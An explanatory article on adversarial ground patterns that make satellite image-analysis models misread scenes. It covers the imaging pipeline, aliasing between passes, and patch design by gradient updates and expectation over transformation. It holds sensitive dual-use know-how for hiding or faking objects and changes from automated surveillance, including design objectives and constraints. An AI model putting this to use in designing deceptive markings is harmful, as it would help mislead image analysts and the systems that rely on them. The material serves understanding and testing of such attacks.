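# Adversarial ground patterns and satellite image processing: how the attacks work and how they are tested

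## Satellite image processing and the ways a ground pattern can enter it

An adversarial ground pattern is a physical marking chosen to make software misread images of it taken from above. It can be a printed sheet on a car roof, a coat of paint, or an arrangement of material on open ground. Software does much of the first reading of satellite images. Maxar's data sheet *WorldView Legion* (2024) gives the capacity of the company's satellites as more than six million square kilometres a day, far more than human analysts can inspect. Programs therefore label scenes, find ships and vehicles, mark changes between two dates and measure terrain height.

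Czaja, Fendley and colleagues believed their 2018 paper, *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, was the first study of such attacks on visible-light satellite images. They edited existing images rather than placing patterns on the ground. Later groups printed patterns and photographed them from the air. *GeoThreat* (2026) targets a newer kind of model, the vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in words.

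### Passes, pixel size and viewing angle

A pass is one occasion when a satellite images a given place, and the revisit interval is the time between consecutive passes. Ground sample distance (GSD) is the distance on the ground between the centres of neighbouring pixels. The off-nadir angle is the angle between the satellite's line of sight and straight down.

WorldView Legion is a good example of a sharp commercial system. According to *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, a guide from the University of Minnesota's Polar Geospatial Center, its six satellites were launched between May 2024 and February 2025, and the operator, formerly Maxar, now trades as Vantor. Looking straight down from 518 km, they record brightness at a GSD of 34 cm and colour at 1.36 m. The pixels grow when the satellite looks sideways, because the ground is farther away and the line of sight meets it at a slant. On a flat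 Earth, a tilt of θ divides the GSD by cos θ in one direction and by cos² θ in the other, so 34 cm grows to about 36 by 39 cm at 20°. Apollo Mapping, a reseller, lists 37 cm at that angle. European Space Imaging's *Maxar WorldView Legion* (2025) advertises 15 collection opportunities a day, from dawn to dusk. Each is a chance to take an image, and it becomes a pass in the sense used here only if someone orders the image.

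Sentinel-2, the European Union's free mapping mission, works on a fixed schedule. Gascon (2025), in *Statut et Perspectives de la Mission Sentinel-2*, gives a GSD of 10, 20 or 60 m depending on the wavelength band, a strip 294 km wide, and a revisit interval of five days at the equator with two satellites, which cross at about 10:30 local time. A third satellite, Sentinel-2A, is adding passes until 31 December 2026 under ESA's *Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign*. Cloud spoils many passes, but *Benefits of the Sentinel-2 mission triplet constellation in 2025* reports that the third satellite provided almost 34% more usable observations over Europe between March and December 2025.

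### From the ground to the pixel

Sunlight falls on the marking, and the marking reflects a certain fraction of it in each wavelength band. That fraction, the reflectance, is the one quantity the attacker controls directly. The atmosphere then changes the light on its way up. Louis (2021), in *Level-2A Algorithm Theoretical Basis Document*, the description of Sentinel-2's correction software, writes the light reaching the sensor from a large uniform surface as

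$$L = L_p + \tau \cdot \frac{E_g}{1 - s\rho} \cdot \frac{\rho}{\pi}$$

Here ρ is the reflectance of the ground, and E_g is the sunlight that would reach a perfectly black ground. The factor τ is the share of the reflected light that reaches the sensor, and s describes how much light the air sends back down. L_p is light that the air scatters into the sensor without it touching the ground. Haze raises L_p and lowers τ, which reduces the contrast between the light and dark parts of a pattern. A small marking also picks up stray light from its surroundings, which the software corrects for separately.

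The optics and sensor come next, and they degrade most patterns more than any other stage does. Each pixel records roughly the average light from its patch of ground, plus some blur from neighbouring patches. Detail finer than the pixels either averages away or turns into a false, coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing. The car-roof print in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), made for aerial photographs, measured about 1.19 by 0.84 m. In a WorldView Legion image, it would span about 3.5 by 2.5 of the sharp brightness pixels. If its sides ran parallel to the pixel grid, between two and six of those pixels would lie wholly inside it. The print would cover only about half the area of a single colour pixel.

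Calibration converts the sensor's raw counts into reflectance as seen from the top of the atmosphere. ESA's *Level-1C Algorithm* does this using a calibration coefficient, the solar spectrum, the sun's angle and the distance between Earth and the sun. None of these comes from the scene, so a ground marking cannot change the conversion. A mirror-like panel is a possible exception because it can saturate the sensor. The Sentinel-2 software excludes saturated pixels from later steps, which would leave a gap in the data.

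### From the pixel to a map or an alert

Suppliers order the next steps differently. ESA corrects for terrain before it screens for cloud. It lays a regular map grid over predefined tiles, uses a stored elevation model to work out where each grid point fell in the original image, and interpolates the brightness from nearby pixels with cubic splines. A marking cannot alter the stored elevation model, but it could affect the correction if it interfered with a ground control point, one of the known landmarks that ESA's *Products and Algorithms* lists as a means of refining the geometry. Interpolation mixes the marking's edge pixels with their neighbours, and cubic splines can overshoot at a sharp boundary and leave a light or dark rim.

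Co-registration aligns images from different passes so that each pixel covers the same ground. According to LifeWatch's *Sentinel-2 Level-2A* catalogue entry, images from different dates align to within a pixel. The remaining error hardly shows on a uniform field, but on a high-contrast pattern it can change a pixel's brightness between dates even though nothing on the ground has moved.

A marking can trigger cloud screening through brightness alone. The Sentinel-2 software first tests reflectance in red light. Pixels below 0.06 get a cloud probability of zero, those above 0.25 get a probability of one, and the probability rises linearly in between. Each later test multiplies the running probability by its own result, so a single zero rules out cloud. White paint passes the first test easily, and Louis acknowledges that bright buildings are sometimes misclassified as cloud. Two checks correct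 some of these errors. In built-up and bare areas, the software reclassifies suspected cloud that has few cloudy neighbours. It also compares two near-infrared bands that see the scene from slightly different angles, because high cloud shifts position between them and a roof does not. A flat white sheet would therefore not reliably pass for cloud, though the early thresholds on their own would let it through. The mask's 20 m resolution also rules out small markings.

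After applying the mask, the software corrects for the atmosphere. It estimates haze from pixels of dense, dark vegetation and then solves the equation above for ρ. An ordinary marking has little effect on the haze estimate unless it imitates or covers many of those pixels. However, the correction assumes that surfaces reflect light equally in all directions, which a glossy sheet does not do.

The analyst's software then cuts the scene into smaller tiles and resizes them to the model's input dimensions. A tile boundary may split a pattern in two, and shrinking a tile averages the pattern again. The model then processes the resized tiles. Because models use context, a marking can affect the output far beyond the area it covers. For example, a strip beside a car can lower a detector's confidence score for the car.

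The model's output may go to an analyst, into a map, or straight into another program. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026) describes a system in which a language model splits a request about a port into ship detection, vessel classification, dock analysis and traffic prediction. Its display shows software flagging ship activity without human intervention. In such a system, a detection error can reach the later stages without anyone checking the image.

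### How a patch is designed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gives a wrong output. In the formal definition used by Czaja and colleagues, a classifier f assigns a label to an image x, and the attacker looks for a change r that alters the label. The attack is targeted if f(x + r) must be a label the attacker chose, and untargeted if it only has to differ from f(x). In the classic version, r is too slight for a person to notice. The same paper points out that this is impractical on the ground, because it would mean subtly recolouring several kilometres of landscape. The practical alternative is a patch, an adversarial pattern that covers one bounded area and may be clearly visible.

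The design loop is the training of a neural network turned around. In training, the images stay fixed and the model's parameters move to reduce its error. In an attack the model stays fixed and the colours of the patch move to increase it. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, give the standard update for altering an image, which carries over to a patch:

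$$\delta_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(\delta_i + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \mathcal{L})\right)$$

The current design is δ_i, and 𝓛 is the loss, which measures the model's error. The gradient ∇𝓛 indicates, for each pixel, whether a lighter or darker value would raise the loss. Each update changes the design by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and Proj moves any value outside the permitted range back into it. For a patch, no change is permitted outside its borders.

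Woo and Lee applied the loop to aerial images of cars. They pasted a patch into the images, ran a detector, and took its highest objectness score, meaning its confidence that some object is present. They added two penalties to that score, one for colours a printer cannot reproduce (weighted 0.01) and one for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels (weighted 2.5). Then they adjusted the patch to lower the total, and repeated. While optimising the patch, they also rotated and rescaled it at random and varied its brightness and contrast. This is a simple form of expectation over transformation (EOT), which designs a pattern to work on average over many simulated viewing conditions.

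A digital test uses software to insert the pattern into an existing image, while a physical test photographs a real pattern in a real scene. The best design can differ between the two. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips around the car worked best and cut average objectness by 85.5%, but in their physical tests the roof patch did better. Digital tests also make simplifying assumptions. Czaja and colleagues treated every pixel as wholly patch or wholly scene, which is reasonable for a large marking but badly wrong for one three pixels wide.

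### What attackers know and want

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's knowledge determines how the design loop can run. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker doesn't know them, and can either design the pattern against a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against the real one, or query the real model and learn from its outputs. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) queries the real model to design patterns of small single-colour squares on aircraft. Its program keeps a population of layouts, combines them into new ones, and retains those that lower the detector's confidence. It needs only the detections that the model returns.

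Researchers disagree about how realistic white-box knowledge is. Guo and colleagues say that real attackers seldom have it. *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021) calls it realistic for the detector it studies, because the developers had published details of the model and its training data, and adds that a defender should plan for the worst case anyway. Both positions seem right for the systems they address. White-box results are best read as an upper bound on attack success wherever the operator keeps its model private.

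The goals fall into a handful of types:

- Hiding an object. Guo and colleagues count a success when the detector returns no box of the right class, or only boxes that overlap the true position too little.
- Creating a false object, so that a detector reports, say, an aircraft on empty concrete.
- Changing a scene's label. The cloud-detector attack belongs here, since it tries to make clear ground read as cloud, which could lead an operator to discard a good image.
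- Hiding a real change between two dates, or inventing one.
- Corrupting a height measurement. Software can compute height by matching the same points in images from different angles, and a pattern that causes wrong matches yields wrong heights.

### Controlling the ground and controlling the file

Many published attacks assume the attacker can edit the image after capture. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, treat that as a separate threat, because a printed decal must still work after printing, lighting and resampling have altered it. They design their decals around three physical constraints: the colours a particular printer can produce, the size of the flat panel on a vehicle, and the detail lost at altitude. To estimate the lost detail, they multiply the number of colour cells across the patch by the GSD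 and divide by the patch's width. A two-metre patch with 256 cells a side, at a GSD of 5.6 cm, has about seven cells across each pixel. At WorldView Legion's 34 cm, it would have about 44, and nearly all the fine detail would be lost.

An attacker with access to the image file is not bound by these limits. They can change every pixel by an amount too small to see and tailor the change to each image. If they also have the model or a good substitute, they can check that the change works before passing the image on. But they first have to break into the system. *Securing Satellite Link Segment* (2024) identifies possible points of entry, including the schedule of image captures and the delivery of images to the ground station. Operators can defend these with encryption and access controls.

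Such defences do not protect against a marking on the ground, because the image accurately records the scene and the file is authentic. Every operator who images the site also captures the same pattern. However, the attacker must choose one design for all passes, seasons and weather, usually without seeing the result, and must leave it where a human analyst or a visitor can find it.

There is little public evidence that anyone has done this to a working system. According to *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023), no publicly confirmed satellite incident was known to have been attributed to an attack on machine learning, though a successful deception might well go unreported. There is clearer evidence of military interest. Defense One (2025) describes Chinese military writing that proposes using coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the visual, heat and radar profile of another, to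 mislead AI-assisted surveillance.

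## Why one pattern looks different on each satellite pass

A patterned sheet left untouched on the ground produces different pixels on each satellite pass because the pixel grid, line of sight, sun position, atmosphere and surrounding ground all change. The least intuitive effect comes from the pixel grid, which can make a fine pattern appear as a coarser one that isn't on the ground.

### How a pixel grid creates false stripes

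Take stripes whose brightness varies smoothly as cos(2πfx), where x is the distance across the stripes in metres and f is the number of light-dark pairs per metre. The sensor records one value per pixel, centred at x_n = ng + d. Here n counts the pixels, g is the GSD, and d is the grid's offset from the stripes on that pass. For any whole number k,

$$\cos(2\pi f x_n) = \cos\left(2\pi\left(f - \frac{k}{g}\right)x_n + \frac{2\pi k d}{g}\right)$$

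The two sides match because their angles differ by 2πkn, a whole number of turns. The pixel values therefore fit stripes of frequency |f − k/g| exactly as well as they fit the real ones. The image shows the coarsest of these patterns, the one whose k brings |f − k/g| to 1/(2g) or below. That limit, one light-dark pair every two pixels, is the Nyquist frequency. Stripes coarser than the limit keep their true spacing, with k = 0, and finer ones alias.

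The last term in the equation matters when comparing two passes. For k = 1, moving the grid by half a pixel shifts the false stripes by half a cycle, so the light and dark stripes change places. Even perfect co-registration cannot correct this, because the two images contain opposite stripes at the same spot on the ground. An attacker cannot plan for the shift either, because nobody can forecast the grid's position to a fraction of a pixel. Even after an image is taken, the operator's estimate of its location can be metres out. Maxar gives the location accuracy of WorldView Legion images, without ground control points, as better than 5 m at 90% confidence.

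Each pixel also averages the light across its width. Averaging the cosine from x − g/2 to x + g/2 gives the same cosine multiplied by

$$\frac{\sin(\pi f g)}{\pi f g}$$

The size of this factor is the share of contrast that survives. At the Nyquist frequency, it is 2/π, or about 64%. *MTF as an indicator of image quality, data efficiency, user friendliness* (Lin, Semple and Tan, 2025) shows the same result graphically. It also shows that the finest stripes vanish when the sensor's response is two pixels wide. At three pixels, 21% of the contrast returns, but with light and dark reversed.

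### Stripes with a period of 0.9 m

Suppose the stripes repeat every 0.9 m, so f is 1.11 per metre, and the sensor has a GSD of 0.4 m looking straight down. On flat ground, the GSD along the look direction is 0.4/cos²θ metres, where θ is the off-nadir angle. It reaches 0.5 m at about 27° and 0.6 m at about 35°.

| GSD along look direction | Off-nadir angle | Apparent period | Contrast after pixel averaging | Contrast with typical sensor blur |
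|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0° | 0.9 m | about 70% | about 22% |
| 0.5 m | 27° | 1.125 m | about 56% | about 10% |
| 0.6 m | 35° | 1.8 m | about 41% | about 3% |

Only the first row shows the real stripes. At 0.5 m the Nyquist frequency is 1 per metre, so the stripes appear at |1.11 − 2| = 0.89 per metre, and at 0.6 m they appear at |1.11 − 1.67| = 0.56 per metre.

The last column is an estimate of total contrast, including the effect of pixel averaging. It assumes a bell-shaped blur that grows with pixel size and leaves 15% of the contrast at the Nyquist frequency. DigitalGlobe's *GeoEye 1 Product guide* (2014) gives this figure for the brightness band of GeoEye-1, which has a GSD close to 0.4 m. The false stripes at 35° therefore appear in the image, but faintly. They could still stand out on uniform ground, where the noise in a good sensor is well under 1% of the signal.

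The apparent period is sensitive to small errors in the geometry. The calculation above ignores the Earth's curvature, which would raise the 35° GSD to about 0.64 m for a satellite at WorldView Legion's altitude. The apparent period would then be 2.2 m instead of 1.8 m.

The table also assumes that brightness varies along the look direction. If the stripes are turned by 90°, the relevant GSD is 0.4/cos θ, or 0.49 m at 35°, which gives an apparent period of 1.08 m. Stripes lying diagonally across the grid have a frequency component along each axis, and each component aliases separately, so the false stripes can run in a different direction from the real ones. On a square 0.6 m grid, the same stripes laid at exactly 45° would not alias. Satellites approach from different directions, so the grid's orientation changes from pass to pass. Rotating the finished image to put north at the top does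 not remove the aliasing caused by the original grid.

The pattern can look different even within a single pass. WorldView Legion's 34 cm brightness pixels would show these stripes at their true spacing of 0.9 m. Its 1.36 m colour pixels would show false stripes about 2.8 m apart, with light and dark reversed and at most about a fifth of the contrast. Software that merges the two into a sharp colour image would then combine two different patterns.

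The appearance of an adversarial patch is harder to predict than that of stripes, because the patch mixes many frequencies in many directions. At a coarser GSD, some of these components survive, some fade and some alias, each by a different amount. The patch looks smaller or blurrier, and its components also combine differently.

### GSD does not determine sharpness

The modulation transfer function (MTF) describes how much contrast a sensor keeps at each stripe frequency, and engineers usually quote its value at the Nyquist frequency. A higher value means sharper images that are more prone to aliasing.

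In *System Characterization Report on the WorldView-3 Imager* (2021), Cantrell, Christopherson and colleagues found that WorldView-3 keeps between 9% and 19% of the contrast at the Nyquist frequency. Sentinel-2 keeps 21% to 37% in its 10 m bands, depending on the band, the satellite and the direction, according to the *Sentinel-2 Annual Performance Report* (2024) by Optical MPC, the consortium that monitors the mission's image quality for ESA. NASA (2024) measured a blur 3.22 pixels wide in an image from one of Planet's small SuperDove satellites. If that blur is bell-shaped, about 0.01% of the contrast survives at the Nyquist frequency, and aliasing in the sensor is negligible.

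An image with a smaller GSD can be blurrier. Lin and colleagues compare two generations of one commercial product. The older had 1 m pixels and a blur about 1.4 m wide, and the newer had 0.7 m pixels and a blur about 2 m wide. They also show that a guide line at Ronald Reagan Airport, about 1.5 m wide on the ground, looks about 10 m wide in a commercial image with 3 m pixels. Someone who designs a pattern from the advertised GSD alone could badly misjudge how it will look in the image the model receives.

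Sharpness also varies between passes by nominally the same system. In *Assessing the Sharpness of Satellite Images*, Anger, de Franchis and Facciolo (2019) estimated the blur in 14,390 images from 153 Planet satellites and scored each image, with higher scores for sharper images. Average sharpness differed between satellites by more than chance would explain. Two images taken on consecutive days by different satellites scored 0.036 and 0.026, and the second had a vertical smear that the researchers attribute to poor stabilisation during the exposure. Terrain correction softened the images further because it resamples every pixel, lowering the average score from 0.031 to 0.025. These are older satellites, but the causes apply to any large fleet.

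### Aliasing in real images

Aerial photographs in *Stitched Panoramas from Toy Airborne Video Cameras* (2013) show aliasing on three identically corrugated farm roofs, each with different magenta and cyan bands. The roofs differed only in their distance from the camera, and the bands shifted from frame to frame as the camera moved. Photographers call these bands moiré. Better cameras suppress them with a filter that blurs the image slightly before the sensor samples it.

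The clearest evidence from orbit concerns Sentinel-2. In *On The Role of Alias and Band-Shift for Sentinel-2 Super-Resolution*, Nguyen, Anger and colleagues (2023) trained a network to turn the satellite's 10 m pixels into 5 m pixels, using PlanetScope images taken within hours as the reference. The network converted aliased patterns into fine detail that closely matched the reference. To find out why, they simulated Sentinel-2 images with and without aliasing, and with and without a small shift between the colour bands. Without a shift, the score was 46.7 decibels with or without aliasing (higher is closer to the reference). Aliasing with a fixed shift raised it to 49.3.

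That result follows from the offset term in the equation. An analyst can't tell false stripes from real ones in a single aliased image, but in a second image on a shifted grid, the false stripes appear in a different place. Satellite designers use the same principle. *Enhancing Image Resolution* (2024) describes India's planned Resourcesat-3S, which has two rows of detectors staggered by half a pixel, and lists SPOT-5 and SkySat among earlier missions that combined offset images. *HighRes-net* (2020) applies the idea to several separate images of one scene. Aliasing may hide the true form of an attacker's pattern in one image, but an analyst with several images may be able to recover it if the pattern and the ground stay the same.

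Solar farms and crop rows are obvious candidates for aliasing, although published measurements over them seem scarce. According to the formula, rows of panels 12 m apart would appear in a 10 m Sentinel-2 band as stripes 60 m apart. With a bell-shaped blur that leaves 30% of the contrast at the Nyquist frequency, the stripes would keep between 3% and 4% of the rows' contrast. Rows 7 m apart would in theory produce false stripes about 23 m apart, but the blur would remove practically all of their contrast. Crop rows less than a metre apart are far too fine for Sentinel-2 and matter only for the sharpest commercial sensors.

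### Resizing can alias the image again

Shrinking an image to fit the model samples it again. In the 0.5 m image, the 0.9 m stripes already appear 1.125 m apart. If the software keeps every third pixel, the pixel spacing becomes 1.5 m and the Nyquist frequency falls to 0.33 per metre. The false stripes, at 0.89 per metre, alias again to |0.89 − 0.67| = 0.22 per metre, a period of 4.5 m, which is five times the period of the stripes on the ground.

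The strength of this second set of stripes depends on how the image is shrunk. Keeping every third pixel preserves the contrast the stripes had in the image, while averaging each group of three pixels leaves about 29% of it. Many resizing programs smooth the image before shrinking it, but some common settings read only a few nearby pixels and skip the rest. Two users of the same satellite image can therefore give their models visibly different patterns.

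Resizing images to a fixed shape can also change a pattern's scale. The software that Czaja and colleagues used cuts out a box around each site and resizes it to 229 by 229 pixels, whatever its size on the ground. A 500 m box then has pixels about 2.2 m apart, and a 100 m box has pixels about 0.44 m apart. If the box around a site changes size between dates, the model receives the same marking at a different scale. The researchers recalculated the GSD after resizing so that the simulated patch kept its correct physical size.

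### Viewing angle and height

Tilting the satellite enlarges the pixels and also makes anything above the ground appear to lean away from the satellite. After terrain correction based on ground height, a roof at height h appears displaced by h tan θ. At θ = 27°, the roof of a 1.5 m car shifts by about 0.75 m, roughly two WorldView Legion pixels, while a marking on the road beside it stays in place. A design that relies on the spacing between roof and road therefore changes with the viewing angle. Walls and trees can also hide part of a marking from one side but not the other.

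In practice, viewing angles vary widely. Maxar's count of daily revisits for WorldView Legion includes images with GSDs from 0.3 to 1.3 m. The 0.9 m stripes would appear at their true spacing at a GSD of 0.3 m, but as false stripes 2.9 m apart at 1.3 m.

### Sun angle and shadow

Sentinel-2 crosses at about the same local time on every pass, so its sun angle changes mainly with the season. At 50° north, the noon sun stands about 63° high in late June and 17° in late December. A one-metre post casts a shadow about half a metre long in June and 3.4 m long in December. A panel 10 cm thick casts a shadow more than 30 cm long in December, about the width of one WorldView Legion pixel.

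Some WorldView Legion satellites fly in mid-inclination orbits, where the local time of imaging drifts. Maxar counts any revisit with the sun more than 15° above the horizon. Shadows can therefore differ in length and direction between passes on the same day. Calibration adjusts for the sun's height over level ground, but it can't remove a shadow or correct for the extra light on a panel that leans towards the sun.

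### Reflectance that depends on direction

The reflectance ρ in the previous section was a single number for each wavelength band, but real surfaces reflect more light in some directions than in others. The bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF) describes this fully by giving the reflectance for every combination of sun and viewing direction. A surface that looks equally bright from every direction is called Lambertian. Matte paint and fine sand are fairly close to Lambertian, while plastic sheeting, car paint and water are not.

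A glossy sheet lying flat acts partly as a mirror. It looks brightest when the satellite is on the opposite side from the sun and at the same angle from the vertical, which is 35° when the sun is 55° high. From other directions, the glare disappears and the printed colours show again. Tilting part of the sheet by 1° turns its reflection by 2°, so different parts of a wrinkled sheet glare on different passes. A field of plants instead looks brightest when the sun is directly behind the satellite, because each leaf then hides its own shadow.

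Optical MPC shows that small changes in viewing angle can change brightness in a satellite image. Sentinel-2 covers its strip of ground with 12 staggered detectors, and neighbouring detectors view the ground from slightly different angles. Where the sea reflects the sun, this produces visible light and dark stripes within one image. A glossy marking near the boundary between two detectors could change brightness in the same way, and its position relative to that boundary depends on the satellite's track. The effect is well established over sea, but nobody appears to have measured it on an adversarial pattern from orbit.

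### Haze, snow and plant growth

Haze can greatly reduce a pattern's contrast. Suppose the dark parts of a pattern reflect 10% of the light and the bright parts 50%. Their contrast, the difference divided by the sum, is 67%. If haze lets 80% of the reflected light through and adds as much scattered light as a surface reflecting 10% would, the contrast falls to 47%. Blue light scatters most, so the colours also shift.

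Atmospheric correction is supposed to reverse the effect of haze, but it depends on a good estimate of the haze. Optical MPC found that 48% of Sentinel-2's haze estimates met the accuracy goal when the software derived them from dark vegetation, and 57% did when it used outside forecast data. The corrected reflectance did better, with 79% of values in a small set of comparisons with ground measurements falling within the allowed error of 5% of the true value plus 0.005. Correction therefore removes much of the difference between a clear and a hazy pass, but a pattern that depends on exact colours will still vary. Thin cloud and its shadow can also change one half of a marking and not the other.

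Snow can hide a flat pattern completely. Rain darkens bare soil, dust dulls bright paint, and plants grow over the edges of a marking or through its gaps. Even if someone keeps the marking clean, its surroundings change, and models respond to those too. Czaja and colleagues show a crop field that looks like two different places because its vegetation changed between two dates.

In a digital test, they also placed the same patch in two similar-looking images of a helicopter landing pad. The classifier labelled the first an office building and the second, correctly, a helipad. Their experiment used only images with an off-nadir angle below 30°, less than 20% cloud and the sun at least 60° above the horizon, so images from the full range of passes would vary more. The images were also not precisely aligned, which moved the patch slightly relative to the scene and makes it hard to attribute the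 patch's failure in the second image to any one cause.

### The delay between colour bands

Some satellites record their colour bands one after another. According to Brockmann Consult, a German remote-sensing company, the delay between Sentinel-2 bands ranges from 0.03 to 2.586 seconds. The processing software realigns the bands for stationary ground, but it can't realign them for fast-moving objects. An airliner flying at 230 m/s covers almost 600 m during the longest delay. Copernicus, the EU programme that runs the mission, published an example from 22 November 2025 in which an aircraft over the Mediterranean appears in different positions in successive bands. The aircraft's height adds to the separation, as it does for high clouds.

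This problem mostly does not affect fixed markings on the ground, but a small alignment error between bands remains. Cantrell and colleagues measured it at up to 0.24 m for WorldView-3. For stripes 0.9 m apart, that is more than a quarter of a period, enough in principle to give black and white stripes coloured edges. The sensor and the processing create these colours, so an attacker cannot print them and a different sensor will not reproduce them. A pattern on a moving vehicle would be affected more, since its colours could separate along the direction of travel.

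### Leftover co-registration error

After alignment, Optical MPC found that Sentinel-2 images from different dates matched to within 5 m for Sentinel-2B and 5.5 m for Sentinel-2A, or about half of a 10 m pixel, at 95.5% confidence. Slides from the *6th S2VT meeting* of the mission's validation team give 4.5 m for Sentinel-2B and up to 6.9 m for Sentinel-2A in summer, with better results when both images come from the same orbital track. *Level-1 Geometry Validation Session* (Clerc and Enache, October 2025) describes performance as very good and equivalent across all three satellites.

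The exceptions are images that the software cannot match to its reference, for example because the site is under heavy cloud or is a small island. Their position can be off by up to 15.5 m at the same confidence level. Offsets between images from different sensors can be larger. Cantrell and colleagues found offsets of up to 28 m between WorldView-3 and Sentinel-2 images. An analyst would have to remove these before comparing the images, because change-detection software may report any remaining shift at the edges of a marking as a change on the ground.

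### Has anyone used these effects deliberately?

The optical effects above are well established, and engineers routinely measure most of them. However, there appears to be no published study of a ground pattern designed to exploit aliasing, directional reflectance or band delay in an attack on satellite images.

The closest work concerns photographs of screens. A screen and a camera sensor are both regular grids. *Moiré Photo Restoration Using Multiresolution Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Yu and Wang, 2018) explains that a slight change in distance or camera orientation can dramatically alter the resulting moiré. Niu, Guo and Wang (2021), in *Moiré Attack (MA)*, used moiré to attack image classifiers. They first photographed four kinds of display with three cameras from several angles, and found that the moiré sometimes made a classifier mislabel the picture.

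Niu and colleagues' high success rates come from a second, digital experiment. They simulated a camera photographing a screen and optimised the noise in the simulated sensor until the classifier failed. With a small limit on the noise, this made the classifier give a wrong label chosen in advance for 97% of 5,000 ordinary photographs. The experiment shows that a classifier can fail on an image that people would dismiss as ordinary moiré. But somebody placing a pattern on the ground does not control the sensor noise, so the result gives little reason to expect the same success from a painted field.

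An attacker could conceivably build a satellite version by choosing a stripe spacing that looks plain from overhead and produces broad bands at 35°. They would need to know the sensor, viewing angle and resizing method. Even then, they could not predict the grid offset, which can swap the light and dark bands between passes. The bands would also be faint, with about 3% of the original contrast in the worked example. Hiding or confusing a pattern this way seems much easier than making a model give one chosen answer on every pass.

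## Designing one pattern to work over many passes

An attacker who wants a pattern to cause the same error on every pass has to fix the design before the first one. If they tune it to a single image, small changes in scale, light or surroundings can make it fail. The standard solution is to tune the pattern on many views at once, which can come from a simulator or an archive of real images.

### Expectation over transformation

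Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced EOT after other researchers had found that adversarial images often stopped working when the camera moved slightly. Their idea was to put the camera's movement into the design loop. Let t be a transformation that turns the attacker's design x′ into the picture the classifier receives, for example a rotation followed by a change in brightness. Let T be the range of transformations the attacker expects, with a probability for each. EOT looks for the design that maximises

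$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(\ell \mid t(x'))\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

The first term is the log-probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label ℓ, averaged over all those transformations. The second is the average visible difference d between the altered object and the original x, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. Because of the logarithm, raising the probability of ℓ from 1% to 10% in a difficult view adds as much to the objective as raising it from 10% to 100% in an easy one. Improving the result in views where the design already works therefore adds little. The design can still fail in some views because the objective is an average.

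Nobody can compute that average exactly, so at each step the program draws a batch of random transformations, works out how changing each colour in the design would affect the result under each one, and adjusts the design using the average of those effects. This requires transformations with usable gradients. Athalye and colleagues get them by writing the rendering of a surface as Mx + b, where M specifies how much each point on the surface contributes to each pixel and b is the background. A satellite image fits this form quite well. M would represent the pixel grid and the blur, and b would represent the haze and the light from the surrounding ground.

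The researchers altered 1,000 ordinary photographs and tested each under 1,000 simulated random changes of scale, angle, brightness, noise and position. The classifier gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time. For textures on ten simulated 3D objects, the average was 83.4%, though some designs scored much lower. The researchers then 3D-printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier called a turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs. It called a baseball an espresso in 59% and correctly recognised it in 10%.

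Athalye and colleagues found that for an adversarial example to withstand a wider range of transformations, it generally needed a stronger, more visible alteration. A ground pattern that has to work in every season and from every viewing angle would probably have to be more conspicuous than one meant for a single summer pass.

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tested which simulated changes matter, though at street level. It built 3D reconstructions of real scenes, fixed a patch to an object in each, and moved a virtual camera around it. Patches designed without EOT almost never worked once the camera moved. Simulating changes of position, scale and perspective gave most of the benefit, while simulating only blur, noise and compression gave almost none. Widening the simulated range helped up to a point, after which the gains became inconsistent. The ranking may not hold for satellite images,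 because these patches covered a fifth of the object and the camera could resolve them. For a pattern a few pixels wide, blur could easily matter more than perspective.

Yuan and Zhang also tested the common shortcut of warping a flat patch and pasting it into a picture. They attached printed patches to seven objects and took about 305 photographs of each. Overall, the shortcut predicted 52% success and the photographs showed 45%. For views from under a metre away and at least 45° off the patch's facing direction, it predicted 60%, but the photographs showed 0.2%. The angle alone does not explain this gap, since the printed patches succeeded 67% of the time at similar angles from one to three metres. A satellite looking 30° off-nadir shortens a flat ground marking by only 13%, so this error should be smaller from orbit. But a test that reports one average over all conditions could hide a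 similar failure.

### Real passes in place of simulated ones

Czaja and colleagues had no full simulation of the places they wanted to attack, so they used real images of each place from several passes. They looked for a single pattern r that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} J\big(t_i(x_i) \oplus t_i(r),\, \ell\big) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(t_i(x_i) \oplus t_i(r)\big)$$

Here x_i is the site on pass i, t_i(x_i) is the satellite's image of it, and t_i(r) is the pattern as it would appear in that image. The symbol ⊕ means overlaying, so the pattern's pixels replace the scene's instead of being added to them. J is the classifier's loss for the target label ℓ, which is small when the classifier assigns ℓ with high confidence. Because J is summed over m passes, one set of colours has to work on all of them.

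The subscript on x is there because both the target and the view change between satellite passes, as crops grow, cars move and people put up buildings. When Athalye and colleagues used EOT, their turtle stayed the same while the view changed. A set of real images contains changes in the target in realistic combinations that would be hard to simulate, but the set is small and can only show conditions that have already occurred.

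A pattern W metres wide spans W/g pixels in an image whose GSD after resizing is g metres. The software resizes every site to the same number of pixels, so a 50 m square spans about 115 pixels if the image covers 100 m of ground, but only 23 if it covers 500 m. Czaja and colleagues built their squares from flat, single-colour elements 0.5 m wide. In the 100 m image, each element gets slightly more than one pixel. In the 500 m image, one pixel covers the area of about 19 elements, so averaging removes most of the design.

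The visibility penalty d had two parts. One discouraged colours that differed from the ground underneath, and the other encouraged the pattern to follow strong edges in the scene, such as rooflines and shadow borders. The researchers gave the second part a hundred times the weight of the first. In one example, the classifier labels a place of worship as a hospital, and they describe the overall visual effect as reasonably subtle.

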